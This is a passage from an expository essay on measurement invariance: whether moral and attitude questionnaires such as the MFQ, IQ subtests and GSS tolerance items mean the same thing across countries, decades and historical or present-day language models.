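Atari and colleagues report earlier work in which the full 30-item version failed at all three levels between Iran and the United States. Some items were also hard to translate, including the one about calling acts wrong because they are unnatural. In five studies with 11,496 people in total, Zakharin and Bates found that five-factor models fitted the MFQ poorly.

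### Groups within one country

People who share a country and a language can still differ in their intercepts. In *The Moral Foundations Hypothesis Does Not Replicate Well in Black Samples*, Davis and colleagues (2016) compared Black and White undergraduates in the United States, using two samples with a total of 1,183 students, and found metric but not scalar invariance. Black Americans are on average both more religious and more liberal than White Americans, as the psychology news site PsyPost explained in its report on the study, and nearly nine in ten people in the MFQ's original validation sample were White.

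Because the loadings were equal for Black and White students, Davis and colleagues could compare relationships across the two groups, and they found that conservatism was less strongly related to authority and purity among Black students. Because the intercepts differed, they could not soundly say which group cared more about purity. A gap in average scores between 1850 and today needs a good deal of supporting evidence, since such a gap cannot be taken at face value even between groups of students at American universities.

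The most favorable results for the original MFQ come from Sweden, where a nationally representative sample of 2,282 adults completed all 30 items. Researchers compared groups by sex, age, education, income, religiosity, political position and preferred party. In most of these comparisons, requiring equal loadings and intercepts across groups worsened model fit only slightly, so researchers can reasonably compare the average scores of, for example, older and younger Swedish adults.

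People with very low income or very little education did not fit the common structure well, and removing them (120 and 149 people respectively) improved the fit. The farthest-left group also fit poorly. It is unclear why education matters, but rating the abstract "relevance" of a consideration may be a skill that people learn at school. If so, the questionnaire would work less well for earlier periods, since most people in 1800 had little or no schooling. However, a historical model mainly represents people who wrote surviving books, and they did have schooling.

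The Swedish data also show that a low CFI can be misleading. When items correlate only weakly, a model that treats them as unrelated already fits fairly well, so no other model can improve on it much. Weakly correlated items may partly explain Iurino and Saucier's low starting CFI of .870, but they would not explain the correlations above 1.00 or the drop of nearly .20 in CFI when the intercepts were made equal.

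### A questionnaire built across cultures

Atari and colleagues wrote the MFQ-2 from scratch, with these failures in mind. They began with 116 statements and dropped the relevance format, which had lowered the agreement between items. Respondents instead rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). The team then cut the list in stages, removing items that nearly everyone endorsed or rejected, or that were weakly related to their own foundation:

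| Stage | Countries | Respondents | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | India, United States | 840 | 90 |
| 1b | India, Iran, United States | 971 | 71 |
| 1c | China, Ecuador, United States | 1,549 | 50 |
| 2 | 19 others, from Argentina to the United Arab Emirates | 3,902 | 36 |

Before the last stage, Atari and colleagues brought back a version of the "team player" item, about being "a good team member", to see whether it would fit with the other loyalty items. It is not among the final 36 items.

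In the 19-country data, the six-factor model had a CFI of .979 when the team analyzed all respondents together, and .896 when they required the same structure in each country. They took the second figure as strong evidence of configural invariance, although it is below the conventional .95. For the intercepts, they used alignment, which tolerates some differences between countries. By a common rule of thumb, a scale is acceptable if no more than 25 percent of its intercepts differ. Care (5.3 percent), proportionality (11.4), authority (16.7), equality (21.9) and loyalty (24.6) met this threshold, but purity (39.5) did not.

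Loyalty only just passed, since 28 of its 114 intercepts (six items in 19 countries) differed and a 29th would have put it over the limit. Purity's items help explain its difficulties. The one that varied most between countries, about treating the human body "like a temple, housing something sacred within," is more closely related to the authority factor (.37) than to purity (.21). The items on chastity and virginity load at .84 and .79, while the other four load below .50. A purity score thus combines two items about sex that are strongly related to the factor with four more weakly related items, including ones on natural medicine and foul language.

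Later tests have mostly supported the six factors within single countries. The structure fitted very well in a Turkish sample of 1,099 adults, although a rival questionnaire, based on the theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, better predicted how generous and cooperative people were in games with real money. Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025), in *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, reanalyzed the answers of 1,049 trainee teachers at a university in Ghana. The six-factor model had a CFI of .980 and an RMSEA of .043, both good by the usual standards.

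The rest of the Ghanaian results are less encouraging. A one-factor model, which ignores the distinctions between foundations, still had a CFI of .956. Moral foundations theory groups the foundations into individualizing (care and equality) and binding (proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity), but the two groupings correlated at .97, so the trainee teachers barely distinguished them. Alpha for purity was only .58. Wild and colleagues found invariance at every level between men and women, but they tested no other country. Their results support comparing male and female trainees at that university, but don't show whether a Ghanaian average means the same as a Belgian one.

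### The dispute over how much non-invariance matters

The Ghanaian trainees also scored close to the top of the scale, averaging 4.31 for authority and 4.30 for loyalty out of 5. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), who work on large international value surveys, argue in *Non-invariance?* that group averages like these can make a questionnaire look non-invariant even if everyone understands it in the same way. They reject the usual inference that a failed invariance test proves people in different cultures read the items differently, and argue that a main cause of these failures is the arithmetic of scales with fixed endpoints.

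The test can show unequal loadings even when the only difference between two groups is that one agrees more with the items. On a scale from 1 to 5, a group with an average of 3 can have a standard deviation of up to 2, if half its members answer 1 and half answer 5. A group with an average of 4.8 can have a standard deviation of at most about 0.87, because most of its members have to answer 5. This leaves its answers less room to vary together, so the estimated loadings can shrink, especially for the items with the most extreme averages.

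Welzel and colleagues would instead judge a measure by whether it relates to other things as theory predicts. For example, they would count it in favor of scores for emancipative values if countries with high scores were also more democratic. They also regard such measures as formative, which means that the items define the construct. An index of household wealth is formative because it adds up possessions, such as bicycles, that need not reflect a hidden cause. The equation at the start of this section, by contrast, is reflective, meaning that an underlying attitude produces the answers.

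Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply to each of these points in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022). They argue that treating values as formative has too little theoretical justification, and that statistical models for ordered categories can handle answers that cluster near an endpoint. They also argue that checking scores against outside variables cannot establish that the scores are comparable, because the check assumes that they are. They give two examples in which ignoring non-invariance substantially distorts the conclusions. In *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, Fischer, Poortinga and colleagues support the objection about outside variables with simulations and data from the World Values Survey, in which biased scores still produced the expected relationships. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert answer both sets of critics in *Against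 the Mainstream* with a mathematical proof that differences in group averages on closed scales generate non-invariance by themselves.

Welzel and colleagues seem right that a failed test doesn't show why it failed. But if the top of the scale cuts off a country's answers, its average is too low, which distorts the comparison even if the cause is arithmetic rather than culture. Checks against outside variables would also be weaker for the fairness scores of two periods than for those of countries. Cross-national researchers have statistics on income, education and elections for dozens of countries, while someone with one model of 1850 and one of 2020 has only two data points, which will always fit some trend.

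On the formative reading, a fairness score is just a summary of six opinions, so Group B's 3.25 is correct because its members agree less that inheritance is unjust. A researcher could report the gap as a difference in those opinions, but not as a difference in concern for fairness. It would be simpler and more informative to report the answers to the six items separately.

How strict the invariance standard should be also depends on the research question. Wild and colleagues report that some researchers require equal error variances, in addition to the other forms of invariance, before comparing raw scores, while others consider configural or metric invariance enough for most psychological research. The weaker standard is reasonable for studies of structure or of relationships between variables, but not for claims that one population scores higher than another.

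### Three repairs and what they require

When a test finds unequal intercepts, the simplest of several ways to continue is partial invariance. Researchers let the item that differs have a separate intercept in each group and estimate the difference in attitudes from the remaining items. In the worked example, doing this for the inheritance item leaves five items that average 3.5 in both groups, and the false gap disappears. The method requires at least two items per construct with equal loadings and intercepts, and preferably more.

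It also requires the researcher to know which items are sound, which they cannot determine from the data alone. The averages in Group B would look the same if its members cared 1.5 points less about fairness and the five other items all had intercepts 1.5 points higher there. Most people would find that less plausible than one odd item, but this is a judgment about the items and not a result of the test. Critics also object that researchers often free one intercept after another until the fit improves, which makes the final model depend on chance features of the sample.

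Atari and colleagues used alignment, a method that automates the judgment. The program first fits the model to each group separately, keeping only the structure the same. It then finds the group averages that minimize the total remaining difference in loadings and intercepts. This total is roughly the sum of the square roots of the differences, which favors a few large differences over many moderate ones. If Groups A and B are taken to have the same attitudes, one difference of 1.5 remains, with a square root of about 1.22. If Group B is taken to care 0.25 less, five differences of 0.25 and one of 1.25 remain, and their square roots add up to about 3.62. The program therefore chooses equal attitudes. Adding up squares instead would have produced the gap of 0.25 that the ordinary fairness score gives.

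Alignment depends on most items being comparable across countries, as Atari and colleagues explain, citing Fischer and Karl's (2019) *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R*. If four of the six items had shifted in the same direction, alignment would treat the two sound ones as the exceptions. The method also needs enough respondents, and Atari and colleagues considered 200 per country adequate for their items.

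Anchoring vignettes adjust for differences in how people use the scale, including uniform differences like the one that made Group C look like Group D. Respondents rate themselves and several short descriptions of invented people, and the researcher compares each respondent's self-rating with their ratings of the vignettes. Gary King and colleagues introduced the method in 2004 and applied it to a question about how much say people have in government. Chinese respondents rated their own say higher than Mexican respondents did, although Mexico had competitive elections and China did not. After the researchers adjusted for the vignette ratings, Mexican respondents ranked higher.

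The method assumes that people apply the same standards to themselves as to the invented characters, and that everyone understands a given vignette as describing the same level of the trait. The second assumption is hard to satisfy for morality. If a vignette describes a captain who has a drunken sailor flogged, a reader today might think him cruel, while a reader in 1800 might think him moderately strict. A vignette that readers understand differently in each period cannot serve as a fixed point for comparing them. Researchers also have to include the vignettes in the questionnaire from the start, because they cannot add them to existing answers.

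### Why one model cannot supply the data

Invariance tests and the repairs based on them need many respondents because they learn the loadings from differences between people. Someone who cares more than average about fairness tends to answer higher on all six fairness items, and the strength of that tendency is what a loading measures. In terms of the equation, the variance of an answer is

loading² × variance of construct + variance of error

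A historical language model is a single respondent. Sampling 200 answers to each item would produce a table with the same shape as the data from one country in Atari and colleagues' study, but whatever attitude the model has stays the same across the samples. The variance of the construct is therefore zero, and all the variation is error. If the model answers each item in a separate session, a high answer on one fairness item does not help predict its answer on the next, so the covariances will be close to zero and no factor loadings can be estimated from them.

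Putting all the items into one session would produce correlations because the model predicts each answer from the text so far, including its earlier answers, and a run of 4s makes another 4 more likely. A factor analysis might then find a strong general factor that comes from repetition. The sampling settings would also affect the result, since changing one number can make the answers more or less varied.

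A researcher could try to get real variation by prompting the model to answer as 200 different people of the period, such as a clergyman in Norwich or a mill owner in Leeds, but this would test how the model portrays types of people the researcher picked. Training 200 models on different selections of old texts would come closer, but it would be very expensive, and the differences between the models would reflect the selection of texts as much as any difference in attitudes. Psychologists can look for factors in the answers of present-day models because there are enough of them, but only a handful of historical models exist.

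Vignettes are the only correction that works with a single respondent, because the researcher compares that respondent's answers with each other, though the meaning of the vignettes may still change. Without them, the researcher has only six average answers for each foundation, which are too few to estimate six intercepts, six loadings and one attitude.

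## Attitude and ability tests repeated over decades

Researchers have asked people in the same country the same questions ten, thirty or sixty years apart. This is closer than translation to using a modern questionnaire on a historical model, and it has the great advantage that real people answered both times. But researchers still disagree about what several of the best-known changes in scores mean.

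### Rising scores on intelligence tests

Intelligence test questions have right answers, but average scores rose so much in the twentieth century that few psychologists think intelligence rose by as much. In 1984 James Flynn compared the scores of Americans who had taken both an older and a newer version of a test, and calculated that the average had risen by about 14 points between 1932 and 1978, on a scale where 100 is the average. Dutch conscripts gained about 20 points between 1952 and 1982 on a test of abstract patterns. Flynn pointed out that if they had really become that much more intelligent, the Netherlands should have been full of geniuses and enjoying a cultural renaissance, but no one had observed this.

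Researchers can examine this doubt with invariance tests. In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) compared cohorts (groups tested in different years) the way other psychologists compare countries. They had new data on three Dutch tests: the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale from 1967 and 1999, the Differential Aptitude Test from 1984 and 1995, and the RAKIT, a children's test, from 1982 and 1993. They also reanalyzed published results from Estonia and Denmark.

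Each test has several subtests, on vocabulary or arithmetic for example. A subtest score takes the place of the answer in the equation for questionnaires, so it equals an intercept plus a loading times ability, plus error. If the loadings and intercepts are the same in both cohorts, the average gain on each subtest must equal its loading times the rise in ability. Here is an invented case in which ability rises by 4 points:

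| Subtest | Loading | Predicted gain | Observed gain | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

Subtest C has become easier for the later cohort, who score 4 points higher on it than equally able people tested in the earlier year. The three gains add up to 13.2 points, and 4.0 of these, or 30 percent, cannot come from a rise in ability.

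Wicherts and colleagues concluded that measurement invariance between cohorts was untenable. Some subtests had uniform bias, meaning the intercept had shifted and everyone in a cohort gained or lost the same amount regardless of ability. The part of a gain that comes from such a shift is not a change in the trait, but the rest may be. This doesn't give a single percentage of the whole twentieth-century rise that is due to bias, because the bias affects only particular subtests. Separating the two parts also requires judging, as in the fairness example with Group B, that the subtests that agree with each other are the sound ones.

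American children gained about 24 points on the Similarities subtest of the Wechsler tests between 1947 and 2002, but only about 2 on arithmetic. Flynn later explained the difference by proposing that more people had picked up the habit of sorting things into scientific categories, which earns points on Similarities. A typical question is what dogs and rabbits have in common, and the best answer is that both are mammals. Flynn suggested that an American in 1900 would have been more likely to say that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, which is a sensible answer but earns little credit. A historical model could lose points in the same way for an answer that was sensible in its own period.

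Some tests are invariant across cohorts, including Raven's matrices, in which people complete patterns of shapes. It was invariant across four German-speaking cohorts (1,223 people in all) tested in 2001, 2011, 2018 and 2024. Scores stagnated in the first decade and rose afterwards. But the test would also be invariant if people had only got better at matrix puzzles, because all the puzzles would become easier together. So the result supports the claim that the later cohorts were better at this kind of puzzle, but leaves open whether they were more intelligent in any wider sense.

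### Tolerance of communists and atheists

In the summer of 1954, around the time of Senator Joseph McCarthy's televised hearings, the sociologist Samuel Stouffer surveyed nearly 5,000 Americans about civil liberties. Interviewers asked whether they would let an admitted communist make a speech in their community or teach in a college, and whether they would remove a communist's book from the public library. They asked the same questions about someone who opposed all churches and religion. Only 27 percent would have let the communist speak, and 37 percent would have let the opponent of religion speak.

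The General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans, began repeating these questions in 1972. By then about 52 percent of respondents would let the communist speak and 65 percent the atheist. Many political scientists concluded that Americans had become much more tolerant.

Sullivan, Piereson and Marcus argued in *An Alternative Conceptualization of Political Tolerance* (1979) that people can only tolerate what they object to. Someone who has nothing against atheists shows no tolerance by letting one speak. Stouffer had chosen mostly left-wing groups, and if Americans had come to dislike those groups less, the percentage of tolerant answers would have gone up without anyone becoming more tolerant.

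Some invented numbers show how much this could explain. Suppose that 20 percent of people who strongly dislike communists would let one speak, compared with 90 percent of everyone else, and that these rates stay constant. If 90 percent of the public strongly dislikes communists, then 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 90 = 27 percent would allow the speech. If that share falls to 54 percent, the result is 0.54 × 20 + 0.46 × 90 ≈ 52 percent. These results match Stouffer's figure and the GSS figure, so a fall in dislike could account for the whole rise without any change in people's willingness to tolerate a group they dislike.

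Sullivan and colleagues addressed this problem by asking each person to pick the group they most opposed, then asking what that group should be free to do. Measured this way, tolerance had changed little between the 1950s and the 1970s. Their later book, *Political Tolerance and American Democracy*, says more bluntly that intolerance was probably as great as ever and that only its targets had changed.

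This conclusion is weak at its earlier end because nobody in 1954 had asked a national sample to name its least-liked group. Any comparison has to assume that most people would have picked communists. That assumption is reasonable, but no later survey can supply the missing data.

Opinion of the Soviet Union offers a partial check on whether Americans grew more willing to let a communist speak only because their dislike faded. *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism*, a review of polls, reports that Americans intensely disliked the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but that by 1973 a majority felt fairly neutral and nearly a fifth liked the Soviets. Opinion then turned sharply negative again and reached a low just after the invasion of Afghanistan. If fading dislike were the only cause, willingness to let a communist speak should have fallen sharply after 1973. Instead it slipped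 from about 60 percent in 1973 to about 55 percent in 1980, still twice the 1954 level. This suggests that something besides fading dislike was behind the rise, though the check is rough because disliking a foreign government is not the same as fearing communists at home.

Rising education is a plausible reason for tolerance to have increased. Bobo and Licari (1989) found that more educated people were more tolerant even of groups they disliked, though earlier work by Sullivan and colleagues had given reason to doubt this. The share of American adults with a college degree rose from about 6 percent in 1950 to about 16 percent in 1980. If the effect of education is real, tolerance of disliked groups should have risen somewhat too, though probably by much less than answers to Stouffer's questions suggest.

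Another reply was that the choice of method made little difference. The political scientist James Gibson compared the two methods in the 1980s and found that they led to many of the same conclusions. Mutz (2023), in *Freedom of Speech in the Post-Floyd Era*, thinks this was probably true only while the groups in the GSS still matched Americans' main political fears.

Mueller (1988) took the most skeptical position in *Trends in Political Tolerance*, which reviewed half a century of considerable fluctuations and suggested that the public may have no attitude toward tolerance that a survey could usefully measure. The public did seem to react to news events in predictable ways. Mueller's suggestion goes too far if education reliably predicts people's answers, as Bobo and Licari found. But an attitude that moves with the news is hard to compare across decades, because the answers to each survey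 partly reflect that month's news. Stouffer's interviewers, for example, worked during a national panic about communism.

Sullivan and colleagues also considered how intolerance was distributed, which an average does not show. They argued that intolerance spread over many groups is safer for society than the same amount directed at one or two, because a majority is less likely to agree on whom to silence. By their account, Americans of the 1970s were about as intolerant as those of the 1950s, but dissenters may well have been safer because the intolerance was spread over more groups.

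The dispute has continued because the GSS has kept its old target groups. Since the 1970s the survey has also covered racists and militarists. *The Realignment of Political Tolerance in the United States* (Chong, Citrin and Levy, 2022) compares answers to these questions from 1976 and 2018 and finds that racist speech had become an exception to the general rise in tolerance. Younger people were more tolerant of it than older people in 1976 but less tolerant in 2018.

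Mutz suspects that there has been a wider change that the old list does not show. The GSS defines militarists as people who support military rule, but a current dictionary defines the word as a derogatory term for someone who wants a strong military. Mutz, who has studied public opinion for decades, had to look it up. In four survey waves between 2020 and 2022, each with between 2,601 and 4,124 respondents, Mutz used the method of Sullivan and colleagues, in which respondents pick the group they are asked about. Those who supported restricting speech overwhelmingly targeted right-leaning groups, especially racist ones. But the same kinds of people were intolerant whether or not the group they had picked was racist, which contradicts the idea that racist speech is a special case. No continuing survey has adopted the method, so there is no long series to compare with that of the GSS.

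Letting respondents choose the target is also not fully neutral, because researchers write the list they choose from. One early list included the Black Panthers and the Symbionese Liberation Army, both of which had recently engaged in violence. Mutz points out that someone who refused such a group a platform may have been objecting to its violence rather than its opinions.

The fixed targets would be useless for a more distant period, but the idea behind the newer method would still apply. A model trained on English writing from around 1700 might show little hostility to communists because its training text would not contain the word in its present sense. The hard case for toleration in England at that time was Catholics, whom the Toleration Act of 1689 had left out.

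### Gender-role items that nearly everyone came to accept

Questions about women's roles have a different problem. Their meaning has mostly stayed the same, but so many people have moved to one side that the questions have stopped distinguishing between them. These are approximate figures from the GSS:

| Question (shortened) | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Would vote for a qualified woman for president if own party nominated her | 74% (1972) | 94% (1998) |
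| Women should run their homes and leave running the country to men | 36% (1974) | 15% (1998) |
| Better for everyone if the man achieves outside the home and the woman looks after home and family | 66% (1977) | 25% (2018) |

The question about a woman president shows a ceiling effect, meaning that so many respondents already give the top answer that it can hardly measure further change. The share of people saying yes can rise by at most 6 points from 94 percent, however much attitudes change.

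Percentages can understate change as they approach 100. Suppose that attitudes toward women in politics follow a bell curve and that a person says yes if their attitude lies above some fixed point. An increase from 74 to 94 percent then corresponds to a shift of the whole curve by about 0.91 standard deviations. If the curve shifted by the same amount again, the share saying yes would rise only to about 99 percent. A chart of the percentages would show a rise of 20 points followed by one of 5, and a reader might well conclude that progress had stalled.

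The ceiling can also shrink the item's estimated loading, as Welzel and colleagues argued for countries whose answers are near the end of a scale. The variance of a yes-or-no item is p(1 − p), where p is the share saying yes, so it falls from 0.19 when 74 percent say yes to 0.06 when 94 percent do.

Janet Spence and Robert Helmreich published the Attitudes Toward Women Scale in 1972. It includes statements on matters such as whether sons deserve more encouragement than daughters to go to college. In 71 samples of American undergraduates between 1970 and 1995, average scores became more feminist over time, correlating with the year at .78 for women and .60 for men. At one university that used the 15-item form in 1972, 1976, 1980 and 1992, the 1992 students were the most egalitarian, but their scores, especially the women's, were bunched toward the top of the scale.

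A student could therefore get a top score in 1992 by rejecting every traditional statement on the scale and still hold views that a harder question would have brought out. Psychologists responded in the 1990s with new questionnaires, including the Modern Sexism Scale, which has statements about whether discrimination against women is still a problem. Such items divide respondents again, but what makes a questionnaire work well in one period may make it work badly in another. These items could hardly have worked in 1950, when few people would have denied that employers treated women differently and many thought it right.

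Researchers can get around this by giving both questionnaires to the same people in some middle year and using those answers to place the old and new items on one scale. School testing agencies do this routinely. The method requires a year in which neither set of items has reached its ceiling or floor. For gender roles, the 1980s might have worked. Linking 1800 to today would require a chain of such years, with respondents in each.

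### Invariance tests of value surveys over time

The MFQ dates only from 2008, so it has no record over several decades. The closest evidence comes from surveys of values. The European Social Survey includes a version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Respondents read descriptions of imaginary people who care about things like tradition, wealth or helping others, and rate how much each person is like them.

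*Measurement invariance of human values across time and countries* covers eleven rounds of that survey between 2002 and 2024, with 374,565 respondents in 261 samples. The theoretical model of values fitted the data as a whole. When the researchers ignored the year of each sample, they could compare countries on their patterns of average values. Comparisons within countries over time had much weaker support. Only 17 of the 35 countries that took part more than once showed metric invariance (equal loadings), which is still not enough for comparing averages. Across all samples, the model's fit worsened over the years, and the structure of the values changed.

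These results are sobering because the conditions were favorable. The surveys were at most 22 years apart, and professional teams asked about broad values that the questionnaire's designers had meant to be universal. People in each country answered in their own language throughout, so translation cannot explain most of the failures. Some failures may come from the arithmetic of closed scales, as with the question about a woman president. Others may reflect real changes in which values go together. Telling these causes apart would require a more elaborate test.

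An older version of the same argument concerns the World Values Survey, which began in 1981. Many researchers use the survey to track emancipative values, an index built from questions on matters such as gender equality, divorce and having a say in public decisions. *The Index of Emancipative Values* (2018) reports that the index is not invariant across countries or cultural zones, and that it mixes value dimensions that relate differently to democracy. The mixing is the greater worry for studying trends, because a large rise in acceptance of divorce could offset a large fall in the wish for a say in public decisions and leave the index flat.

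Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, defend the index by testing its links to outside variables, a test that Welzel and colleagues later repeated. They argue that the averages of whole societies can be strongly linked to other variables even when the index's items do not converge at all among individuals.

Over time that test becomes much too easy to pass, because any two things that rise steadily will correlate. The average scores of American women on the Attitudes Toward Women Scale rose fairly steadily from 1970 to 1995, so they must also correlate with the number of households that owned a microwave oven, which is not evidence that the scale is valid. A researcher would need something more specific, such as a change in scores that followed a sudden change in the law and occurred only where the law applied.

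### Why 1700 is a harder case than 1954

These disputes all concern periods of at most two or three generations, and in each case people answered the questions at both the start and the end of the period. Wicherts and colleagues could detect the shifted intercepts only because they had many individuals' scores from both the earlier and the later year. Sullivan and colleagues had no data on which groups people liked least in 1954, but they did have Stouffer's interviews from that year to interpret.

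Survey researchers can also investigate a doubtful item while people who remember the earlier period are still alive. They can give half of a sample the old wording and half a new one, and measure the difference. They can ask respondents to say in their own words what they took "militarist" to mean. With a survey as regular as the GSS, they can also compare the answers of people born in the 1940s across decades, to see whether members of that generation changed their minds or younger people with different views replaced older ones.

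Researchers can't do any of this for 1700, because no sample of people from that time answered a common set of questions. George Gallup's national polls began in 1935, just early enough for researchers to put archival Gallup questions to a model of 1930. The evidence for earlier dates consists of petitions, court records, sermons and a few elections with a narrow franchise. If a model of 1700 scores lower on fairness than a present-day model, a researcher who suspects a shifted intercept has no survey answers from the period to estimate it from.

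## Moral questionnaires given to present-day language models

Present-day models are much easier to test than a model of 1700. Researchers can give a model the same item thousands of times, change a word and try again, and compare the answers with those of living people. They have done this with moral questionnaires since about 2022 and now have a fair amount of evidence about what affects the scores.

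### From a prompt to a foundation score

Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave the MFQ to four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 (Babbage, Curie, DaVinci2 and DaVinci3) and to Google's PaLM. Their procedure had six steps:

1. The prompt opens with the questionnaire's instruction and the six possible answers in words, from "not at all relevant" to "extremely relevant."
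2. An example shows the expected format by pairing the sentence "The sky is blue" with one of the six answers.
3. One MFQ item follows, and the model supplies an answer. Every item gets a fresh prompt, so earlier answers cannot influence later ones.
4. The researchers repeat this 50 times per item. They vary at random which answer the example shows, in case the model copies it.
5. The most common of the 50 answers becomes a number from 0 to 5.
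6. The mean of a foundation's six items is its score, just as for a human respondent.

The 50 repetitions are less informative than they sound. The GPT-3 models ran at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model give its most probable answer each time, so nearly all the variation came from the six versions of the example. Taking the most common answer can also hide a close split between two very different answers. The possible answers were always listed in the same order, so the procedure could not detect a preference for options near the top or bottom of the list.

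Abdulhai and colleagues added up the differences between a model's five foundation scores and the averages of several human groups. DaVinci2 was 1.23 points from the conservatives in an anonymous online sample and 4.03 points from the liberals. PaLM was closest to South Korean conservatives (0.90), followed by South Korean moderates (0.93). Without political instructions, most of the models were closest to conservatives. Telling DaVinci2 that it was politically conservative moved it further from the online conservatives, to 2.44 points, because its fairness score dropped and real conservatives rate fairness highly. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the model had absorbed a caricature of conservatism.

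### Scores across languages, personas and developers

*Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) gave four models the official translations of the MFQ-2 in Arabic, Chinese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Russian and Spanish, with 100 repetitions per language. These are the average scores of two of the models, on the MFQ-2's scale from 1 to 5. The Western group is English, French, Spanish and Russian.

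| Foundation | GPT-4o-mini, Western | GPT-4o-mini, other | MistralNeMo, Western | MistralNeMo, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.64 | 4.27 | 3.97 | 3.13 |
| Equality | 2.59 | 3.08 | 2.66 | 2.40 |
| Proportionality | 4.00 | 3.96 | 3.43 | 2.83 |
| Loyalty | 3.67 | 3.60 | 3.14 | 2.68 |
| Authority | 3.59 | 3.81 | 3.26 | 2.99 |
| Purity | 3.47 | 3.21 | 2.84 | 2.60 |

Aksoy takes such differences as a sign of cultural bias. That is plausible for GPT-4o-mini, which scored higher on care in the Western languages but higher on equality and authority in the others. MistralNeMo and Llama 3.1, however, scored lower on all six foundations in the non-Western languages. A model that tends to give lower ratings in languages it handles less well would produce the same pattern, whatever the items were about.

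The prompt may have affected the scores too. To stop the models from refusing, Aksoy forbade words such as "cannot" and "however," and also "any negative sentences on the subject of the prompt." A model could easily treat the last rule as an instruction not to disagree. Nearly all the differences between the two groups of languages were statistically significant, but this means little because 100 repetitions of one model can't be treated as 100 respondents. Repeating a prompt gives a more precise estimate of how the model answers that prompt, but doesn't show how it would answer a slightly different one.

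*Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Münker, 2025) used one questionnaire, the MFQ-2, and varied the persona. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models answered it 50 times as someone from each of 19 cultures for which human data existed. Human scores for loyalty, authority and purity differed considerably between cultures, while those of Llama 3.1 8B were much more alike. Mistral 7B's scores were more spread out, but on 34 of the 36 items its answers did not differ significantly between cultures, so most of the spread may have been noise. Qwen 2.5 7B's answers did differ significantly on 34 items. Larger models were not reliably closer to the human scores. On Münker's distance measure, where 0 is a perfect match, Mistral improved from 3.49 to 1.04 with size, but Qwen got worse, from 0.82 to 1.14.

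In *Political Bias in LLMs* (2025), Münker gave the original MFQ to openly available models with conservative, moderate and liberal personas. The liberal personas matched real liberals better than the conservative ones matched real conservatives (average squared errors of 0.67 and 0.97). The example prompt in the paper has a small flaw that could affect such results. It lists six labels, from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 5, but limits replies to numbers from 1 to 5, so a model that followed the instruction could not answer "strongly disagree".

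Personas unrelated to politics or nationality can also change the scores. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), one persona raised the tested models' average authority and purity scores, another raised loyalty and fairness, and a third lowered the scores for most foundations. A model's MFQ score is therefore always the score of some character, even if the researcher has not specified one.

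*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) replaced the questionnaire with 116 Moral Foundations Vignettes, one-sentence descriptions of someone doing something questionable. In one loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly the company did last year. The model rates each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). Kirgis compared 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI with a nationally representative American sample. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity (the vignettes' name for purity) more leniently. The gap was largest for loyalty. For almost every developer, the more capable models were further from the human averages.

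This liberal profile is the opposite of what Abdulhai and colleagues found. The models with this profile were newer and had more training on human preferences, which may well account for the change. The vignettes also differ from MFQ items, and Kirgis suggests that loyalty in particular may conflict with honesty, which developers train for directly. The earlier, conservative result could also have come partly from how the models handled the answer scale.

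### Option order, labels and a false moderate

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the U.S. Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models, the largest with 175 billion parameters. The questions were about plain facts, such as the respondent's sex, health insurance and income. Each question had a list of lettered answers, and the researchers recorded the probability that the model assigned to each letter, to see whether the models' answers resembled those of the American population.

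The researchers measured how evenly the answers were spread with normalized entropy, which is 0 when one answer gets all the probability and 1 when all answers are equally likely. The American population splits almost evenly by sex but very unevenly on whether someone has given birth in the past year. A given model's answers had about the same entropy on both questions, which suggested that the content of the questions had little influence.

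The researchers then shuffled the answers while keeping the letters in alphabetical order, so that each answer appeared under each letter. An unbiased model would give every letter the same average probability. All the models showed a substantial bias involving the letter A. Moving A to another place in the list did not remove the bias, so it was partly due to the letter itself. Models with a few billion parameters or fewer often chose A almost regardless of the question. GPT-1900, the model of nineteenth-century text, is about that size, with 3.3 billion parameters.

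Once averaging over all the orders had removed the bias, the answers of base models were almost perfectly even on every question. The answers of instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question but mostly came no closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

Suppose a model always picks the first option on the MFQ. It scores 0 on every foundation if the options run from 0 to 5, and 5 if they run from 5 to 0. A researcher who averages the two orders gets 2.5 throughout, which looks like the profile of someone with moderate views on everything. The table compares this model with three others. Its last two columns give the averaged answers to the MFQ's unscored items, on whether it matters morally that someone was good at math and on whether it is better to do good than to do bad.

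| Invented model | Score, 0 listed first | Score, 5 listed first | Average | Math item | "Do good" item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Picks at random | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Always picks the digit 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Responds to content, with moderate views | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |

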